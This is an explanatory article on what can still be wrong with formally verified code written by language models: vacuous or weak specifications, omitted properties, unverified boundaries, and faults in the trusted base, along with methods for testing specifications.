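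Type checkers take the least effort to use, and most teams already have one. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects ordinary Rust code that could use memory after releasing it. It needs no loop invariants, usually finishes in seconds or minutes, and works the same way on a model's code as on a person's. But types describe only a small part of what a program should do. If a model wrote an `increment` function that subtracted one, the type checker would accept it, because it still takes and returns an integer.

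## What can still be wrong with a program that has been formally verified?

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, forecast that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering, mainly by making it cheaper. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, spent 20 person-years proving 8,700 lines of C correct, or about half a person-day per line. For most software, the bugs cost less than such a proof would. Kleppmann expected language models to take over the proof writing within a few years, and considered it an ideal job for them because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. Kleppmann would also prefer a proof of model-written code to human review.

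The forecast about cost is holding up well, since two researchers and an AI agent have already verified a kernel of similar size in 102 days. But Kleppmann also warned that the difficulty would move to the specification, because someone has to check that the proved properties are the ones that matter. A model may write the specification too, and later experiments suggest a considerable risk of losing something in translation, which Kleppmann had thought "manageable". A verified program can also fail because the specification omits something, or because the software or hardware the proof relies on is faulty.

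### Three meanings of "verified"

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three claims that people tend to merge when they call model-written code verified:

1. The verifier accepts the program.
2. The proof refers to the specification, which many systems keep in a separate file.
3. The specification captures what the user wanted.

Their example is a request for the largest number in a list. Suppose the specification file defines a condition, `MaxCorrect`, which requires the result to be in the list and no number in the list to exceed it. A model then writes a method that always returns 0 and has no `ensures` line. Dafny accepts the method without checking it against `MaxCorrect`, because without a postcondition there is nothing to prove about the result.

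Adding `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)` would make Dafny reject that method, unless the specification itself is too weak, as it is here:

```text
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) { r >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{
  r := 0;
}
```

For the list 5, 3, 7 this method returns 0, which satisfies the specification. The first two claims are now true and the third is false.

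To measure the gap between the first two, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code and conventional software converts it to Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of short programming problems, with ten attempts at each.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
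| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The likely cause is the original system's prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied. The prompt's example has a method with no postcondition, followed by a few inputs with their expected outputs. During verification, Dafny assumes that those outputs are correct, and it checks them only when the program runs. It therefore proved things like termination, but usually not that the answer was right. Even so, 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed the ordinary tests. Only 77.4% passed an extended set of tests, so at least 355 of the 1,625 programs Dafny had accepted, more than one in five, failed.

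The 1.9% figure somewhat overstates the problem. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a missing reference does not make a proof empty. A method that doubles a number can fail their check even if it directly states `ensures r == 2 * x`, which is a complete specification. A condition that is always true would pass if it had a name in the specification file. The 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs with no postcondition are firmer evidence. The experiment covered only one model and one prompt style, so other systems may do much better.

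VCG, the system built by Vempaty and colleagues, rejects any method whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. Even so, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs on one set of Rust problems (11.5%) failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. These failures could come from bad specifications, the conversion from Dafny to Rust, the test software or wrong expected answers, but the team did not sort them by cause.

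They also tested the specifications on the second set. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 also had a specification that passed. Some of the others may have failed for technical reasons, but the result suggests that a correct program often comes with a faulty specification, which can't be relied on to catch mistakes in the next version.

### When a model writes the specification

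A model that sees the code while writing the specification may just describe the code. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty C programs and their plain-language requirements, without revealing that the programs were wrong. A good specification should make such a program fail verification. Only about a quarter of the programs got a specification faithful to the requirement, and GPT-5.5 did barely better than the two cheaper models.

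The verifier accepted a wrong program in 185 of 2,709 cases, or 7%. In 111 of these, the specification reproduced the program's faulty behaviour, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose the fault. The 7% is less reassuring than it looks, because verification usually failed on correct programs too. With the same inputs, GPT-5.5's specifications led to a successful proof for only 25% of the correct programs, so a failed proof is little evidence that a program is wrong. Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which probably made the results worse.

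Hiding the code from the model does not solve the problem. When GPT-5.5 was given only the requirement and the function's signature, the share of correct programs it verified fell to 10%, largely because a model cannot write invariants for a loop it has not seen. Wang and colleagues also had the models derive the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement before seeing the code. Across the three models, this raised the number of faulty programs with a faithful specification only from 676 to 680. Adding rounds of feedback from the verifier and a model acting as judge raised it to 799, still under 30% of the faulty programs.

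A specification can also be too weak even when the code is right. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification weak if it permits more than one output for the same input. The paper's tool shows that a specification is strong by having Dafny prove, from the specification alone, that two calls with the same input must give the same output. It shows that a specification is weak by altering the program until it finds a version that still verifies but gives a different output.

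One method in their data calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification required only that the number not be negative. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returned 462. A version that always returned 0 also passed verification.

Silva and colleagues found 3,323 of 3,910 specifications weak, but one of their two sources deliberately included weak ones, so the errors in the existing labels are more informative. In that source, a model had been asked for one strong and one weak specification per problem, and 70% of the supposedly strong ones in single-method files were weak. People had labelled the other source, and 20 of its 218 labels were wrong. In 19 of those cases, the person had labelled a weak specification strong.

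A weak specification, which allows several outputs for the same input, is not always a mistake, since there can be more than one shortest route between two places. Even a specification strong enough to allow only one output can be wrong, because that output may not be what anyone wanted.

### What specifications leave out

Most specifications set no limit on running time, which is one reason so many of the verified contest solutions from Breen and colleagues were too slow to pass the original tests. This mattered more on harder problems. Their system verified solutions to 75 of 100 easy problems, and 32 of those passed the contest's own tests. It verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium problems, but only 6 passed, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. A specification can limit running time, for instance by having the program count its steps, but someone has to think of adding the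 limit, and it makes the proof harder.

Security is also easy to leave out, including protection against the timing attacks described earlier. Another gap can appear where a verified program handles outside input. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. A Claude agent ran over 105 million tests on it with hostile or random input and found no memory errors in the verified code. But a 156-byte ZIP file with a stated size of several exabytes crashed the program. The code that reads archive headers, which had no proofs, tried to reserve that much memory.

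A verified core still has to work with unverified databases, parsers and caches, a difficulty that Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* calls the boundary problem. Preconditions create the same problem on a small scale. Dafny makes sure that every Dafny program calling the `Divide` method shown earlier passes a divisor above zero. But once the method is converted to Python, ordinary Python code can pass zero, and the loop will never end.

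An omission in the specification can also go unnoticed because the current code happens to be right. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once, although the program did. When researchers disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, the broken version still passed verification. Much like the undocumented retry safeguard in Treude's example, this protection could be lost if a model regenerated the program from its specification, and the new version could still pass verification.

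### What the proof relies on

Every proof has a trusted base, the parts that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For a Dafny program, these include Dafny's verifier and compiler. *Baking for Dafny* (2025) explains that compilation takes two steps, first into a language such as C# or Rust and then through that language's own tools, and that a user has to trust both. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) notes that nobody has proved the verifier correct. Nobody has proved the compiler correct either, and people have found bugs in both that undermine the guarantee. Nezamabadi and colleagues have built verified replacements that cover part of the Dafny language.

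The trusted base also includes axioms, which the verifier accepts without proof. If one axiom contradicts the others, every statement becomes provable, including false ones.

Lean's kernel is much smaller than Dafny's verifier, but it has had faults too. According to a July release note from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol found a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect a separate tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. That tool is the better choice for a team that accepts proofs from a model.

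The attack on lean-zip also exposed a fault in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24 bytes. If *n* is close to the largest number the processor can hold, the sum wraps around, and the runtime reserves about 23 bytes for a huge amount of data. The data then overwrites the memory that follows.

The hardware and its formal description are at the bottom of the trusted base. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that most of CompCert's bugs were in its final stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. It recommends checking the formal description of those instructions against the real processor.

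These faults are less worrying than errors in a specification. Many teams share the same verifier, runtime and processor, so a fault that one team finds gets fixed for all of them. A specification usually belongs to one project, and nobody else will find its mistakes. Even when the specification comes from a widely used standard, people can make mistakes in writing it out formally. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports two errors in the formal specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard, in a verified library by the company Cryspen, and a third error in one of the proofs. The series presents one side of a bitter dispute, and Cryspen had written shortly before that nobody had found bugs in its verified code.

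### Testing the specification

One remedy is to test a specification as if it were a program. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that turns a postcondition into a small program and runs it on correct and wrong outputs. A good postcondition accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one. The typical problem in the paper's benchmark had about 2,600 wrong outputs, generated from faulty versions of the solution and from small changes to correct answers.

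The tool found 60 incomplete postconditions among 1,006 problems, after experts had reviewed them. One was for a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list and returns −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition also accepted −9 and −8 because it didn't rule out other negative positions. The tool could convert only 85% of the postconditions. Some of the rest cover an unlimited range of values, which no program can check one by one.

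In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) test each specification before a model writes any code. Their "multi-modal" verifier combines random testing, automatic proof and step-by-step proof in Lean. For each sample input, it checks that the precondition allows the input and that the postcondition accepts the expected output and no other.

In one task, a program had to decide whether a list was a rotated version of a sorted list. The draft postcondition stated that if the result was true, the list had this property. For the list 1, 2, 3, the right answer is true, but the postcondition also accepted false because it put no condition on that answer. A program that always returned false would therefore have passed verification. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixed the postcondition.

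Of 188 specifications that the system wrote, all but five were correct or defensible. A model acting as reviewer had missed seven errors, and random testing caught two of them. Three of the five remaining faulty specifications wrongly excluded some outputs in edge cases that the sample inputs did not cover. The same tests helped Feng and colleagues find problems in about 10% of the reference specifications in two published benchmarks. On one benchmark, nine minutes of testing found 13 problems. Trying to prove that the specifications matched took about eight hours and helped bring the total to 16.

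The third check assumes that each input has a single right output, as in most contest problems. It would raise false alarms for a program that may return any one of several shortest routes.

All these methods need examples of right and wrong behaviour, and a model can write those as well. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) had GPT-5 write examples for 43 requirements in Alloy, a specification language, and 96% of the examples were correct. They ran the examples against thousands of wrong specifications that students had written. On average, they missed 38% of the wrong specifications when they used one valid and one invalid example per requirement, and 6.4% when they used five of each.

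GPT-5 had the most trouble where the requirement was ambiguous. One rule stated that a professor cannot teach colleagues, and the intended meaning of "colleagues" was people who teach a course together. In all three runs, GPT-5 took it to mean any other professor, as many of the students had. A model that wrote both the specification and the examples would probably not catch such a mistake.

### Can people review the specification instead of the code?

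Kleppmann hopes that developers will one day read only the specification and ignore the model's code, as they now ignore machine code. The 60 postconditions that got past the VeriContest reviewers show that experts miss things even in short specifications for well-defined problems. People may do better with examples. Feng and colleagues suggest showing users some inputs with the outputs that the specification accepts. Users can then notice, without training in formal logic, that −9 makes no sense as a position in a list.

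Length is the other obstacle. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) argues against the belief that specifications are simpler than code. *The Specification Spectrum* similarly argues that formal specifications for messy real-world applications are often longer and much harder to write than the program. VeriContest gives this some support. Its specifications have a median of 26 lines, against 33 for the code. The best model wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.2%, though models have seen far less formal logic than code in training.

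A specification can stay the same while the code grows, so line counts are not conclusive. The requirement that a sorted list contain the same items in order is equally short for a ten-line routine and for a heavily optimised one with hundreds of lines.

Some properties are also short to state for a program of any size. The best example is equivalence to an older version, where the old program serves as the specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a translation of all 1,276 statements in a textbook from the proof language Rocq to Lean. The team defined what counts as a correct translation once, for the whole class of tasks, and software checked every case. The project took about two days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand. Proving equivalence suits a model that acts as a compiler or converts old code, but an equivalent program keeps the old one's bugs, and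 a new program has no older version to match.

Other short properties are useful but incomplete. One of lean-zip's main theorems, only four lines long, is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. On its own, that theorem would also hold for a library that left the data unchanged. It does not require the compressed version to be smaller or to be in a format that other programs can read.

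*Intent Formalization* (2026) favours class invariants, which are rules that every object of a given kind must satisfy, such as that no account's balance may fall below its overdraft limit. One well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions, making human review practical. A team building a new business application will often do better to prove a few such rules, check them against examples and test the rest of the program than to attempt a complete specification that nobody can review properly.
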